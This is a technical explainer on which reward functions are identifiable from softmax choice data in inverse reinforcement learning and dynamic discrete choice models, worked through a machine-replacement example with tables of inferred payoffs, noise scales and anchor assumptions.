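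An owner following a softmax policy would keep worn machines far less often if the payoff for running one were −1,000, so an observer could tell the two payoffs apart. Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones because their frequencies show how much better one option is, as well as which is better.

Economists reached their version separately. Magnac and Thesmar credit Rust with showing in 1994 that these models are not identified in general, and set out to measure by how much. Working mainly with two periods, they proved that the observed choices are compatible with exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions once the researcher fixes four things:

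- the discount factor
- the distribution of the shocks
- the current payoff of one reference action in every state
- the value of that action next period.

Without those four, the model is not identified. Different settings lead to different payoffs that fit the same data equally well.

Cao and colleagues later gave the full equivalence class of rewards for the entropy-regularised model over an infinite horizon. An economist would describe the numbers that choice probabilities leave undetermined as one action's payoff in each state, while Cao and colleagues describe them as the value of each state. If β and the shock distribution are known, the two descriptions are equivalent, because fixing either set of numbers determines the other.

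The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor the observer assumes. If the observer keeps the replacement cost at 1 but takes β to be 0.5 instead of 0.9, the inferred payoff from running a new machine falls from 1.21 to 0.84, and that from running a worn one falls from −0.18 to −0.54. Both sets of payoffs, each with its own β, fit the choice probabilities perfectly.

### The log-policy reward

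The simplest member of the class comes from setting V(s) = 0 in every state, which leaves

r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

The first column of the table uses the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s). If every state has value zero, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The value of a state is the log-sum-exp of its action values, which here is the log of the sum of the probabilities, or log 1 = 0, consistent with the assumption. The softmax of these action values is π, so this reward produces the observed policy.

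*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that this reward is the true reward shaped by the potential −V(s), where V is the true state value. This shaping moves everything the owner expects from the future into today's payoff, which gives Q(s,a) − V(s).

The log-policy reward fits the choice probabilities perfectly but does not explain them. Taken literally, it means that owners rarely replace new machines because they dislike replacing them. The owners place no value on having a new machine next period, and the durability of machines and the price of a replacement play no part. An observer can compute this reward from choice frequencies without knowing how machines wear or how patient the owners are.

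It also works for every transition law and every discount factor, because the future terms are zero in every case. The choices in a single, fixed environment therefore can't show that the owners look ahead. Magnac and Thesmar attribute this point to the economist Charles Manski, who observed in 1993 that every dynamic model of this kind has a static equivalent with β = 0.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call log π a *myopic reward* and use it to connect IRL to imitation. Behavioural cloning fits a policy by maximum likelihood, while a common form of IRL searches for the reward under which the expert's behaviour falls least short of the best achievable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these are the same optimisation problem, even with a finite sample, if the candidate rewards are the logs of the candidate policies. An IRL method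 can therefore return something labelled a reward while doing exactly what an imitation method does.

### When the problem has a last period

Many decisions have an end date. Suppose that the owner's business closes after T periods and that the machine is then worthless. Policies and state values now depend on the period t as well as the state, and rewards may too. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the set of rewards that fit:

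rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + Vₜ(s) − β E[Vₜ₊₁(s')|s,a], with V = 0 after the last period.

Knowing the end date doesn't help much, because it fixes only the value of what comes after it. Every earlier state value is still free. Over ten periods, the machine has 40 payoffs and 20 free probabilities, so the probabilities leave 20 numbers undetermined instead of two. For example, a bonus for holding a worn machine in the final period doesn't affect the final choice, because the machine's condition is already set by then. A charge one period earlier can cancel the bonus's effect on the previous choice.

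Choice probabilities reveal much more about the reward if the payoffs are the same in every period. Suppose there are two periods with the original made-up payoffs of 2 for running a new machine, 0 for running a worn one and −1 for replacing either. In the last period, the owner considers only immediate payoffs and keeps a worn machine with probability 0.73. One period earlier, when the owner could still run a new machine in the next period, that probability is only 0.36.

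| | Keep if new | Keep if worn |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Last period | 0.95 | 0.73 |

In both states, the log-odds of keeping are 1.56 lower in the first period than in the last. The payoffs are the same in both periods, so the difference must come from future value and equal β times the gap between V(new) and V(worn) in the last period. Dividing by β = 0.9 gives a gap of 1.74. Each payoff equals log π(a|s) + V(s) in the last period. The observer knows log π(a|s) from that period's choices and now knows the gap in V between the two states, which together determine all four payoffs up to a single common constant.

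Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021) on deterministic transitions. Their result requires that the observer know the terminal reward, that the agent be able to reach every state by the final decision, and that different sequences of actions change the time spent in each state in enough independent ways. The last condition fails if, for example, a worker alternates between day and night shifts whatever they do, so their choices can't reveal how much they like the day shift itself.

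This result depends mainly on the assumption that payoffs are constant over time, which can be wrong. Owners might neglect their machines near closing time because maintenance has become more of a nuisance, but an observer who assumed constant payoffs would attribute the change to the lower value of the future. The assumption can be at least partly tested, because it requires the log-odds in the example to shift by the same amount in both states. If payoffs can vary freely over time, this test is unavailable and the extra information is lost.

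### States the agent never visits

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. If every machine in the records starts new and the observer sees only one choice for each, the payoffs in the worn state could be anything.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the exact result for finite horizons, including problems with continuous states and actions. Two rewards produce the same distribution of observed histories if and only if they differ only by a potential and by arbitrary changes to payoffs in places the agent reaches with probability zero. If the policies must also agree in unvisited states, the rewards can differ only by a potential.

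A softmax agent with finitely many actions takes each one with positive probability, so the states it can reach depend only on where it starts and how the transitions work, not on the reward. Coverage is therefore a limited problem in theory, but it is more serious in a finite sample because the estimated log-odds are very sensitive to rare choices. If owners replaced a nearly new machine once in 1,000 observations, one more replacement would change the estimated gap in action values by about 0.69, half the gap between keeping and replacing a new machine in the example. If they never replaced one, the estimated gap would be infinite.

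### Fitting choices and recovering a reward

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the ambiguity of a data source as a partition of all possible rewards. Two rewards are in the same group if the source would produce identical data under both, so a learning algorithm could converge to either. For softmax choices in a known environment, each group is one of the equivalence classes above.

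The likelihood of any set of observed choices is therefore the same for every reward in a class. Testing on held-out data doesn't help tell these rewards apart, since the three rewards in the machine table predict new choices equally well. A good score on such a test, like the route-matching rates in Google Maps, is evidence about the policy. A perfect fit doesn't confirm the model of planning either. If the researcher puts no restrictions on the reward, then for any policy that gives each action a positive probability, there is a reward that fits it, even if the policy is that of an owner who decides by rolling dice.

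This ambiguity doesn't matter for imitating the owner's choices in the same environment, but it prevents an economist from determining what a replacement costs the owner. In the table, replacing a worn machine has a reward of −1 under one reward function and 0.42 under another. Choosing between them requires a fact or an assumption from outside the choice data.

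## The unit of reward and the size of the noise

So far we have assumed that the observer knows σ, the size of the noise. In practice, the observer sees neither the payoff shocks nor the weight a demonstrator puts on entropy. When σ is unknown, choices leave the unit of reward undetermined, in addition to the one number per state.

### Why choices reveal only r/σ

Multiply every reward and σ by the same positive number c. To find the new action values, we can again guess and check. If they are cQ(s,a), the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

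c r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) cσ log Σ exp(cQ(s',b)/(cσ)).

The factor c cancels inside the exponential and multiplies both terms outside it, so the whole expression equals cQ(s,a), which confirms the guess. The softmax policy depends only on Q/σ, which hasn't changed. Choices can therefore reveal at most r/σ.

An owner with small payoffs and small shocks behaves exactly like one with large payoffs and large shocks. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) find the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a rational player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic player with a lot at stake.

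Changing σ alone alters behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that the owner becomes an exact optimiser as σ falls to zero and picks every action equally often as σ grows without limit.

We can now write down every combination of reward and noise scale that fits a policy:

r(s,a) = σ [ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β E[v(s')|s,a] ], for any function v and any σ > 0.

The function v represents the freedom in the reward's level, which potential shaping describes, and σ represents the freedom in its scale. The machine's reward therefore has three undetermined numbers instead of two.

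Fixing the level of the reward doesn't fix its scale, because zero stays zero whatever we multiply it by. Suppose we set the reward for replacing a machine to zero in both states, and owners replace new machines 20% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time. They then earn 2.21 from running a new machine and 0.82 from running a worn one if σ = 1, or 4.42 and 1.65 if σ = 2.

Knowing the price of replacement doesn't determine the scale either. If replacement is known to cost 1 in both states, running a new machine earns 1.21 and running a worn one earns −0.18 when σ = 1. When σ = 2, they earn 3.42 and 0.65. Both sets of payoffs fit the choices perfectly.

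Fixing σ does not fix the level of the reward, because adding shaping terms from any potential leaves the policy unchanged. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) therefore fixes the level by requiring the rewards in each state to average zero across actions, and fixes the scale separately by requiring the whole reward vector to have length one.

### Different conventions for the same behaviour

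Economists who use logit models usually set σ = 1. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire writes the scale as μ = 1/σ and shows that the data identify only the product of μ and each coefficient. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists, which matters when someone applies the model in a specific setting.

"Set the noise to one" can mean different things. Gumbel shocks with σ = 1 have a standard deviation of about 1.28, while *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) uses normal shocks with a standard deviation of 1. If an owner chooses one of two actions 80% of the time, the gap in action values is 1.39 under the first convention and 1.19 under the second.

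In entropy-regularised IRL, the researcher often chooses the weight on entropy as a setting in the code. Maximum-margin IRL, an older approach that seeks a reward under which the expert clearly beats the alternatives, has no σ. Doubling the reward doubles the margin without changing what an exact optimiser does, so the method needs a cap on the size of the reward, which may limit the reward vector to unit length or bound each entry.

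The linear-programming method of Ng and Russell keeps every state's reward between −1 and 1. In O'Briant's version, the solution can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the bound determines the size of every nonzero reward.

O'Briant also tried adding payoff shocks to Abbeel and Ng's projection method. As that algorithm converges, its candidate reward shrinks towards zero. This is harmless when the agent optimises exactly, but with shocks of fixed size the simulated agent ended up wandering at random. O'Briant had to rescale the reward to the range from −1 to 1 at every step.

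For pairwise choices, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses another rule, which requires the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The table applies several of these conventions to the machine, with the reward for replacing it set to zero in every row. The last row assumes that accounts show that running a new machine is worth $3,000 more per period than replacing it.

| Convention | Running a new machine | Running a worn machine | σ |
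|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale of 1 | 2.21 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Entropy weight of 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Rewards sum to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Reward vector of length 1 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Dollars | 3,000 | 1,119 | 1,357 |

Every row gives the same choice probabilities, so 2.21 is not evidence of a stronger preference for new machines than 0.94. The choice probabilities are comparable, as is the ratio of the two payoffs, which is 2.68 in every row. Rewards are also comparable after conversion to a common unit, such as dollars or multiples of σ.

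Taking ratios of rewards removes their scale but not their level. If replacing costs 1 instead of nothing, the first row becomes 1.21 and −0.18, and their ratio is about −7 instead of 2.68. Researchers therefore need to agree on the level before they compare ratios.

The conversion also requires a value for σ. econirl leaves maximum-margin IRL out of its bus-engine comparison because that method's unit-length reward has no link to the choice model's noise scale. We could rescale the reward to best fit the choices, but that would mean estimating a softmax model on top of the original method.

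The choice of σ is harmless only if the reward can scale with it. If a neural network can output only rewards between −1 and 1, and the task is a one-off choice between two actions, the largest possible gap in reward is 2. With σ = 1, the model then can't give either action a probability above about 88%, so it would be a bad fit for an expert who picks the same action 99% of the time. A smaller σ would solve the problem. Penalties on large rewards similarly make the fit depend on σ.

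### What a payment of 0.5 does

The scale matters for predicting the effect of a payment. Suppose a manufacturer offers owners 0.5 every time they replace a machine. To find the new policy, we add 0.5 to the reward for replacing in both states and solve the soft Bellman equation again.

| | Replace if new | Replace if worn |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 20% | 50% |
| Payment of 0.5, with σ = 1 | 27% | 60% |
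| Payment of 0.5, with σ = 2 and the original rewards doubled | 23% | 55% |

Before the payment, the two models agree exactly. Afterwards they differ because the payment of 0.5 is half the noise scale in the first model and a quarter of it in the second. A payment of 1 in the second model would produce the 27% and 60%.

The level does not cause this disagreement. Two rewards that differ by a potential still differ by the same potential after we add 0.5 to replacement in both, so they predict the same response. An economist could therefore get the level badly wrong and still forecast the effect of this payment correctly, but would need the right σ.

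We can run the same calculation backwards to measure σ. Suppose the manufacturer pays $500 and replacement rises to 27% and 60%. The payment is then worth half of σ, so σ is $1,000. If replacement rises only to 23% and 55%, σ is $2,000. An owner who keeps a new machine 80% of the time values keeping it σ log 4 more than replacing it, which is about $1,386 in the first case and $2,773 in the second.

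A trial like this is unnecessary if we know the money value of some difference in reward that potential shaping can't change. In the machine example, one such difference is the advantage of keeping a new machine now and replacing it next period over replacing it in both periods, which is 2.21 when σ = 1. If that advantage is worth $3,000 according to the accounts, σ is 3,000/2.21, or about $1,357.

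The invoice alone wasn't enough because the price of replacement doesn't determine how much better it is to run a machine than to replace it. In econirl's simulated bus problem, by contrast, the model assumes that running a bus with no mileage costs nothing, so the replacement cost, 2.0 in units of σ, is a difference from a known payoff. If an engine cost $8,000, σ would be $4,000, and the operating cost of 0.01 would be $40 per period for each unit of mileage.

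Choice modellers often use prices that vary within the data to set the unit of utility. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example from EPFL, fixes the coefficient on cost at −1, so utility is measured in Swiss francs and the other coefficients are amounts that travellers would pay. The analyst then has to estimate the noise scale instead of setting it to one. Both conventions give the same choice probabilities, but measuring utility in francs makes the effect of a ten-franc discount easy to calculate.

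### Different groups, different noise

Comparisons between groups can be misleading even when the researcher uses the same method and convention throughout. Suppose the owners above belong to depot A. Depot B has the same payoffs but twice the σ, perhaps because its records omit more of what its managers know. Its managers replace new machines 32% of the time and worn ones 49% of the time.

An analyst who sets σ = 1 and the reward for replacing to zero at both depots will estimate payoffs of 2.21 and 0.82 at depot A, but 1.11 and 0.41 at depot B. Noise twice as large at depot B would halve both estimates in this way, even if the true payoffs were the same at both depots.

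In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups differ only in scale. The analyst first fits a separate model to each group, then fits both groups together with the same coefficients and one extra number for their relative noise. If the joint model fits about as well, the groups may differ only in scale, and the analyst can then test whether their scales are equal. If it fits much worse, their tastes differ by more than a common multiple, so no single ratio measures their relative noise.

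In a travel-choice example from Biogeme (2018), a software package for estimating choice models, the groups share a cost coefficient of −0.357 and a time coefficient of −0.374, but one group has its own scale of 4.18. If that group's tastes really were the same, fitting it alone with σ = 1 would give coefficients of about −1.49 and −1.56. The group would seem to care four times as much about both money and time, although its willingness to pay for a faster trip would be the same.

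Some researchers think that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes arises because some consumers choose more randomly than others, which scales all their coefficients down together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) describes this argument, develops a model that allows for differences in both taste and scale, and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets.

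Hess and Train (2017) object to how people interpret such models, because the extra "scale" parameter picks up correlation between coefficients across people, whatever its cause. For example, people who hate walking to a bus stop may also hate waiting at it, because both are unpleasant in the rain. This shared dislike would show up in the parameter as lower noise. So a good fit for the scale model does not establish that people differ in how randomly they choose.

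The objection applies beyond one family of models. "This group chooses more randomly" and "this group cares less about everything we measured" imply the same r/σ, so no test on the choices alone can distinguish them. Expressing each group's coefficients in money avoids the problem for willingness to pay, but it hides any difference in how much the groups care about money.

### Estimating the temperature in IRL

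IRL researchers face the same issue when their demonstrators vary in skill. They usually call σ the temperature and its inverse the rationality coefficient. Some recent papers fix this coefficient in advance, and others estimate it.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) takes the softmax coefficient as given and infers only the action values and rewards. A Bayesian method starts from a prior over rewards, and the spread of that prior implies a unit of reward. If the coefficient is wrong, the method can't simply rescale the rewards to compensate, because the prior makes very large or very small rewards unlikely.

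If several demonstrators share one reward and we have fixed its level, each demonstrator's choices identify that reward divided by their own σ. A demonstrator whose estimated reward is half as large as another's has twice the noise. The data identify the relative temperatures, and only the overall unit of reward remains free. A baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't use this information, since it assigns each demonstrator a temperature before fitting the reward.

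The advantage disappears if the demonstrators can also have different rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each demonstrator a precision 1/σ and a reward equal to a shared reward plus a personal bias. They note that the true shared reward is not the only one that maximises the likelihood. If the biases are unrestricted, any shared reward can maximise it, because each person's bias can offset the change. Something other than the likelihood therefore has to keep the biases small.

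*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gets outside information by instructing the demonstrator. Its model has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature of the task, since a person may pay attention to some features and neglect others. The demonstrator performs the task freely, then repeats it after being asked to attend to particular features. The researchers assume that rationality is high for those features the second time and that the reward is the same both times. They can then treat earlier neglect as inattention rather than indifference, provided the instruction didn't change the person's goal.

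Virk and colleagues estimate the temperature and reward together. Their method first uses least squares to estimate the reward weights divided by the temperature, then separates the two by assuming a length for the weight vector. If the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, assuming a length of 1 gives a temperature of 0.4, but the relative weights are still correct. The method also works only if play isn't uniformly random, since a reward of zero fits uniform play at any temperature.

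TRAIL-IRL estimates several rewards and several temperatures from unlabelled paths. Each path comes from one reward and one temperature, and every reward can occur with every temperature. Zhu and colleagues prove that long enough paths identify all the rewards and temperatures if the transitions are known, every state is reachable from every other, and all rewards are centred and have norm one.

The method was applied to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The best model by the study's criterion had four rewards and three temperatures (0.544, 0.801 and 1.048). With four rewards and only one temperature, the criterion was 198 points worse, a very large gap.

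I think this is good evidence that birds with similar preferences differ in how consistently they follow them, but only if consistency means r/σ, the size of the reward relative to the noise. The competing model also had to use rewards of length one, so it couldn't represent a bird whose preferences were the same but stronger. Without that restriction, a model with one temperature and more rewards would fit exactly as well. Instead of giving the most regular storks a lower temperature, it would give them rewards 1.93 times as strong as those of the least regular storks.

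The claim that the same three temperatures apply across all four rewards also depends on how one measures a reward's length. Zhu and colleagues compute it with weights they choose for each state and action. Other weights would generally change the four lengths by different factors, and the temperatures would no longer match.

The storks' behaviour is another reason not to equate temperature with error. Birds with higher temperatures tended to be further ahead on the migration route. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading birds flew irregularly while searching for rising air, and followers used the leaders' movements to find it. If that happened here, some of the "noise" was useful exploration that the reward function left out.

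## Assumptions that single out one reward

Even with the noise scale fixed at σ = 1, choice probabilities leave one number per state undetermined, so recovering a single reward requires an assumption that determines those numbers. Economists usually assume that the payoff of one action is known in every state. Other researchers restrict the form of the reward or observe the same agent in more than one setting. Only some of these assumptions can be tested against choice data.

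### Recovering the reward from an anchor action

An *anchor action* a₀ is one whose reward r(s,a₀) the observer knows in every state. The action can differ from state to state, and observers often set its reward to zero. If the observer also knows the policy, the transition law P and the discount factor β, exactly one reward function fits the policy. Kang, following Magnac and Thesmar, proves this in three steps.

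The first step is Hotz–Miller inversion, in which the log-odds give the gap in action value between the anchor and every other action. Only the anchor's own value is then missing in each state. The second step writes that value in two ways. The softmax formula gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), and the definition of Q gives Q(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + β E[V(s')|s,a₀]. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = r(s,a₀) + β E[V(s')|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

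The observer knows everything in this equation except V, since the unknown rewards of the other actions don't appear in it. The equation has no log-sum-exp, so it is linear. Its right-hand side is a contraction, like that of the soft Bellman equation, so it has only one solution.

The third step puts this V into the Bellman equation, rearranged as before to give the reward of every action:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s')|s,a].

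Kang sets the anchor's reward to zero, but econirl's version of the proof works for any known payoff.

### Two anchors for one machine

Owners in the running example replace new machines with probability 0.2 and worn ones with probability 0.5, and β = 0.9. Suppose first that replacing a machine earns nothing in either state. Replacing always leads to a new machine, so the equation for a new machine involves only V(new):

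V(new) = 0.9 V(new) − log 0.2, which gives V(new) = 16.09.

For a worn machine, V(worn) = 0.9 × 16.09 − log 0.5 = 15.18. The third step then gives the payoffs from keeping:

- new: log 0.8 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 15.18 = 2.21
- worn: log 0.5 + 15.18 − 0.9 × 15.18 = 0.82.

Suppose instead that keeping a machine earns nothing. Keeping always leads to a worn machine, so we start with V(worn) = 0.9 V(worn) − log 0.5, which gives V(worn) = 6.93. V(new) is then 6.46. This gives the earlier reward with the generous trade-in price, where replacing earns −0.96 for a new machine and 0.42 for a worn one. The table also includes a third assumption, explained below, that the two payoffs in each state average zero.

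| | Replacing earns 0 | Keeping earns 0 | Payoffs average 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | 2.21 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Replace a new machine | 0 | −0.96 | −0.79 |
| Keep a worn machine | 0.82 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Replace a worn machine | 0 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| V(new) | 16.09 | 6.46 | 8.16 |
| V(worn) | 15.18 | 6.93 | 7.94 |

The first two rewards should differ by shaping with a potential equal to the difference in their state values. That potential is 6.46 − 16.09 = −9.63 for a new machine and 6.93 − 15.18 = −8.25 for a worn one. Keeping a new machine leads to a worn one, so shaping adds −9.63 + 0.9 × 8.25 = −2.21, which changes the reward from 2.21 to 0. Replacing a worn machine leads to a new one, so shaping adds −8.25 + 0.9 × 9.63 = 0.42, which changes the reward from 0 to 0.42. The other two entries also change by the expected amounts, −0.96 and −0.82.

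### Whether an anchor assumes anything

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it fixes the reward's location without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". They point out that if the anchor's payoff is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, and predictions may fail even though the model fits the choices perfectly. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, accept both points. They note that data can't refute a reference payoff of zero without further restrictions, but they call setting it to zero "not completely innocuous".

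Kang is right about behaviour, because the three steps work for any policy that gives every action a positive probability and for any list of anchor payoffs. An anchor therefore excludes no pattern of choices, so choices in one stationary environment can never show that it is wrong. Rawat and Rust are right about the reward, since infinitely many rewards fit the same choices and the anchor selects one of them. That one is the owner's reward only if the owner's payoffs match those the anchor assumes.

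The overall level of the anchor's payoff can be chosen freely. If the observer misstates that payoff by the same amount in every state, every inferred reward is wrong by that amount, but predictions about behaviour don't change, because adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't affect behaviour under any transition law. For the machine, behaviour is the same whether we set the replacement cost to 0 or 1, but assuming that the cost is the same for a new machine as for a worn one is a substantive claim. With 100 states, an anchor consists of one free number and 99 claims about how its payoff varies across states.

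Suppose that replacing a new machine costs 1, but replacing a worn one costs 1.5 because of a disposal fee. An observer who has seen only the invoices sets both costs to 1. The observer infers that running a new machine earns 1.21 and running a worn one earns −0.18, but the true figures are 1.66 and −0.23. The estimate is much further off for the new machine, even though the observer had the right anchor payoff in that state. The overlooked fee makes worn machines look more valuable than they are. Keeping a new machine leads to a worn one, so the observer needs less immediate profit to explain why owners keep new machines.

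Setting the payoff of one option, the anchor, to zero in every state can have consequences in a sequential problem, because the anchor's payoff in the next state is part of the value of reaching that state. The same assumption has no consequences in a one-off choice, which doesn't affect which state comes next.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others, such as the one in a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) that Rawat and Rust describe. The study follows people reading serialised fiction, who can stop at any episode. Stopping earns nothing and leads to a final state with no value, so the anchor equation needs no recursion and V(s) is −log π(stop|s). If 10% of the readers who reach a given point in a story stop there, access to the rest of the story is worth 2.30 at that point.

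Leaving a market is a less convincing anchor, since what a departing firm gets for its equipment may depend on the equipment's age and on who else is selling. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters*, explain that choices don't separately identify the cost of entering a market and the scrap value a firm receives on leaving, but do identify the difference between them, which is the sunk cost of entry. An observer can compute this sunk cost from choice probabilities without knowing β, so an economist who needs only that quantity doesn't need the anchor.

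### Knowing an average instead of one payoff

Observers sometimes know something about payoffs without knowing the payoff of any one action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor to a *reference policy* μ(a|s), whose average reward g(s) the observer knows in every state. Averaging the third-step formula over μ gives

V(s) = g(s) + β E[V(s')|s,μ] − Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s),

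where E[·|s,μ] averages over the actions as well as the next states. This equation has one solution for the same reason as before, and an ordinary anchor is the case in which μ always picks a₀. If μ picks every action equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state average zero, as in the last column of the table. Zhu and colleagues used this convention for their storks. As a claim about the machine, it is hard to believe, because it requires the average payoff from keeping and replacing to be the same whether the machine is new or worn.

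A more useful choice of μ is the owners' own policy. Suppose a trade association publishes average profit per period by the condition of the machine, but doesn't record whether owners kept or replaced it. If the averages, in units of σ, are 0.77 for new machines and −0.59 for worn ones, the formula gives payoffs of 1.21 for keeping a new machine, −0.18 for keeping a worn one, and −1 for replacing a machine. The observer can therefore recover the cost of replacement without data on what owners paid. This works only if recorded profit is the whole reward apart from the shocks, so it fails if owners also dislike the disruption of a replacement.

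*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a medical example in which a researcher uses records of past outcomes to measure rewards relative to standard care. The researcher may know the long-run value of standard care from each state instead of its average reward in one period. The paper shows that the two assumptions are equivalent, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the long-run value gives the one-period reward.

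A reference policy also helps when people rarely take the anchor action, because an estimate of log π(a₀|s) is then very noisy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports that its method was more stable than DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-based method, in experiments where the anchor action was rare or there were many actions.

### Restricting the form of the reward

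Most applied economists give the reward a formula with a few unknown coefficients. For example, a bus model with 100 mileage bands and two actions has 200 payoffs and 100 free choice probabilities. If running costs rise from zero in proportion to mileage, and replacement has the same cost at every mileage, two coefficients determine all 200 payoffs. The same two coefficients have to reproduce 100 probabilities, so the formula could easily fail to fit the data.

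Rawat and Rust require the formula to have fewer coefficients than there are free choice probabilities. That isn't enough by itself, because some combination of the coefficients may still act as a potential. For example, suppose that keeping a machine earns m and replacing it costs p in every state. Adding 1 to m and subtracting 1 from p raises every payoff by 1, so choices can reveal only m + p, however many states the model has.

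A formula can also contain an anchor that is easy to miss. The bus formula has the same replacement cost at every mileage, which is the same assumption as the anchor above. If the formula fit 100 probabilities with two coefficients, that would be evidence that it describes behaviour. But it wouldn't establish that the replacement cost is constant, because potential shaping can make that cost vary with mileage without changing the fit.

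### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine learning researchers often assume that the reward depends on the state and not the action, as when a robot earns a reward for being at its goal however it got there. Adversarial IRL relies on this assumption for its main guarantee.

The assumption of a state-only reward fails for the machine because no reward r(s) fits the choices. Under such a reward, keeping has the value r(s) + 0.9 V(worn) and replacing has the value r(s) + 0.9 V(new). The gap between them is 0.9 [V(worn) − V(new)] in both states, so owners would keep new and worn machines with the same probability. But they keep new ones 80% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time. Choice data can therefore test this assumption, unlike an anchor.

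If owners had kept machines 40% of the time in both states, the assumption would have passed the test and determined the reward up to a constant. The log-odds of keeping would be −0.405, so V(new) would exceed V(worn) by 0.405/0.9 = 0.45. The future is the same from either state, so this whole gap would have to come from the current reward, with a new machine earning 0.45 more per period than a worn one.

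Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be the only one. Kang's condition for uniqueness is that no potential, apart from a constant, has the same expected value next period under every action. For example, suppose a machine can be in good, fair or bad condition and there are two kinds of service. A cautious service always leaves it fair, and a risky one leaves it good or bad with equal probability. Raising the payoff of a good machine by 1 and lowering that of a bad one by 1 doesn't affect the choice between the services, because the expected change is zero under both. The choices therefore don't identify the difference in payoff between a good machine and a bad one.

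*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The agent then chooses actions uniformly at random, both when one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest and when all states have the same reward.

Their main result covers deterministic problems with a last period, where the reward can depend on the action but doesn't change over time, as in the two-period machine above. They draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every pair can eventually lead to every other, the policy over a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant exactly when no number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. One point with an arrow to itself is enough, because that arrow is a cycle of length 1.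 The machine example meets this condition because keeping a worn machine can be followed immediately by keeping a worn machine again.

The condition is useful for designing experiments because it depends on the environment, not the unknown reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value in a maze should let the mice choose to stay in place.

### Fewest changes or fewest features

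If rewards vary over time, knowing the end date still leaves one number undetermined for every state and period. Shehab and colleagues choose among the possible rewards by preferring simple ones. One version looks for a reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last period, finds the longest stretch that one constant reward can explain, then starts a new stretch with a new reward. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

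The other version looks for a reward that combines as few features as possible, with weights that change over time. The features are unknown. Finding the smallest number of features requires minimizing the rank of a matrix, so the method solves an easier convex approximation instead.

These preferences make sense when the researcher has reason to expect stable tastes. If a factory's maintenance pattern shifts once, after a change of manager, a single change in reward is a more natural explanation than a slightly different reward every month. Observed choices can't refute a preference for the fewest changes, since the algorithm can always add another change to make the reward fit, though they can refute the stronger claim that the reward never changed. Several rewards may tie for the fewest changes, in which case the algorithm just picks one.

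### Watching the same agent in two environments

The missing state values combine with the transition law, so a change in transitions can reveal them. Suppose a manufacturer improves its machines so that a new one, if kept, stays new half the time, while the payoffs stay the same. If replacing earns the same in both states, as in the table's first column, owners will replace new machines 16% of the time and worn ones 58% of the time. If keeping earns nothing, as in the second column, the figures are 22% and 46%. Both rewards fit the choices made before the improvement, but an observer who also sees the choices made afterwards can tell them apart.

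Cao and colleagues prove the general result. For each state-action pair, the observer can write the same unknown reward in terms of the policy, transitions and state values of either environment. Setting the two expressions equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown state values. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine the state values up to a constant, the reward is also determined up to a constant.

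The machine example has four equations and four unknown values. One constant always remains undetermined, so there are only three numbers to find, and the spare equation tests whether one reward can explain both sets of choices. Using two environments also makes it possible to test an anchor, which can't be done with one.

The two settings can instead share transitions and differ in their discount factors. For the machine, any two different values of β would be enough. People with the same payoffs and different, known discount factors are harder to find. Rawat and Rust cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and discount factors.

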